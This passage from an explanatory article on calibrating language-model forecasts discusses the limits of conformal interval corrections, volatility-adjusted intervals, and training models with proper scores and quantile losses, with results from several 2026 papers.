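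The score at the 99% level fell by 54%. Averaged over the three main models, the reductions were 25%, 28% and 59% at the three levels. The reduction is largest at 99% because the penalty for a miss is ten times as large there as at 90%, so it is worth making the intervals much wider to avoid misses. The corrected 99% intervals also contained close to 99% of the answers.

### What the guarantee leaves out

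The guarantee applies to average coverage over similar questions. If a model's corrected 90% intervals contain 98% of outcomes for prices and 82% for election results, and both topics are equally common, average coverage is 90%. Someone who uses only the election forecasts would still get overconfident intervals. Correcting each topic separately solves this if each has enough past questions.

The past questions must also be as unfamiliar to the model as the new ones. If the researcher fits the correction on events from before the training data ends, the model may have memorized many of the outcomes. The miss scores will then be small, and the correction will be too small for real forecasts.

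A change in volatility breaks the guarantee because the new errors come from a different distribution than the old ones. If a correction gives 90% coverage in a calm market with normally distributed errors, and volatility then doubles while the intervals stay the same width, coverage falls to 59%. Measuring misses relative to the model's own interval helps only if the model widens its intervals when volatility rises. With a width response of 0.39, as in the stretching example, the intervals widen by 31% and coverage is only 72%.

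Prediction intervals can have the right coverage on average but cover too few outcomes in some periods. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, by Jason Cho and David Matteson, examines three time-series models, not language models. Their 80% intervals for daily bike rentals covered about 80% of outcomes overall, but less than 60% over some runs of 100 forecasts.

Standard conformal methods for time series sometimes made coverage less consistent. For New York's electricity demand one to four steps ahead, the uncorrected intervals from Chronos, one of the three models, covered 76% of outcomes. Over runs of 100 forecasts, coverage typically differed from the 80% target by 8 points. Four conformal methods brought average coverage to 78–80%, but the typical deviation rose to 12–16 points.

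One reason is that some of these methods react only to whether the last interval missed. In the version that Cho and Matteson tested, a miss widened the next 80% interval on each side by 4% of the average past error, however large the miss was. After a sudden jump in volatility, it takes many misses for the intervals to become wide enough. Cho and Matteson instead forecast the size of the next error from the squares of recent errors, using GARCH, a standard model of changing volatility. This reduced the typical deviation for electricity to under 6 points. But the approach requires a long run of forecasts for the same series, and most questions put to language models are one-offs. For those, a researcher with enough data can fit separate corrections for calm and volatile periods.

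### Training on outcomes instead

Conformal prediction widens a model's intervals by a rule but doesn't make its forecasts better informed. Training can change both the centre and the width of each forecast. A proper score is a natural training objective because it rewards a model for stating its actual probabilities. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest using the log interval score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the scores its answers receive, but they haven't tried it.

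*Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement learning to forecasts of real events. Training improved the calibration score for numerical questions by 0.31 to 0.38, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions changed by only 1.3 percentage points. This suggests that training mainly improved the model's estimates of its own uncertainty. The full system also stores written lessons from earlier forecasts. The paper compared it with other forecasting systems built on the same models, using a relative weighted interval score, which combines several interval levels and is better when lower.

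| Underlying model | Full system | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.737 | 0.871 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.865 | 0.909 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.835 | 0.823 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.900 | 0.893 |

Only one of the four models gained substantially, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of training and the stored lessons. The software around a model can also affect results more than either. With GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the alternative systems scored 4.152, probably because a few of its intervals were badly wrong.

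A proper score works only if the researcher applies it to the right quantity. In *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context*, Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to read a text and predict 99 quantiles of a distribution, such as the prices of an Airbnb listing. Each listing had several observed prices. If every quantile is trained with the pinball loss on the listing's median price, the model learns how uncertain that median is. With many prices per listing, the median is nearly certain, so the predicted quantiles bunch together and no longer reflect the spread of actual prices. Applying the pinball loss to each observed price avoids this. Minimising the absolute difference between predicted and observed quantiles also avoids it when each listing has enough prices, and this worked best in their tests.

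The final method gives each quantile its own token in the prompt and adds the price distributions of similar listings. For the smallest model, it reduced the average error of the predicted quantiles from 32.6% to 27.2% compared with an earlier method, and made the 90% intervals less than a third as wide. The CRPS skill score, where 1 is perfect, rose only from 0.44 to 0.47. The CRPS is too insensitive to the outer quantiles to show whether the much narrower intervals still contain 90% of prices. Measuring coverage on listings outside the training data would show whether they do.

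Training also requires far more data and more access to the model than a correction does. Training the Airbnb models took 768,001 examples and access to the model's weights, while 99 resolved questions are enough for a conformal correction, even if the model is available only through its text output. Researchers can also combine the two methods if they fit the correction on outcomes that weren't used in training.
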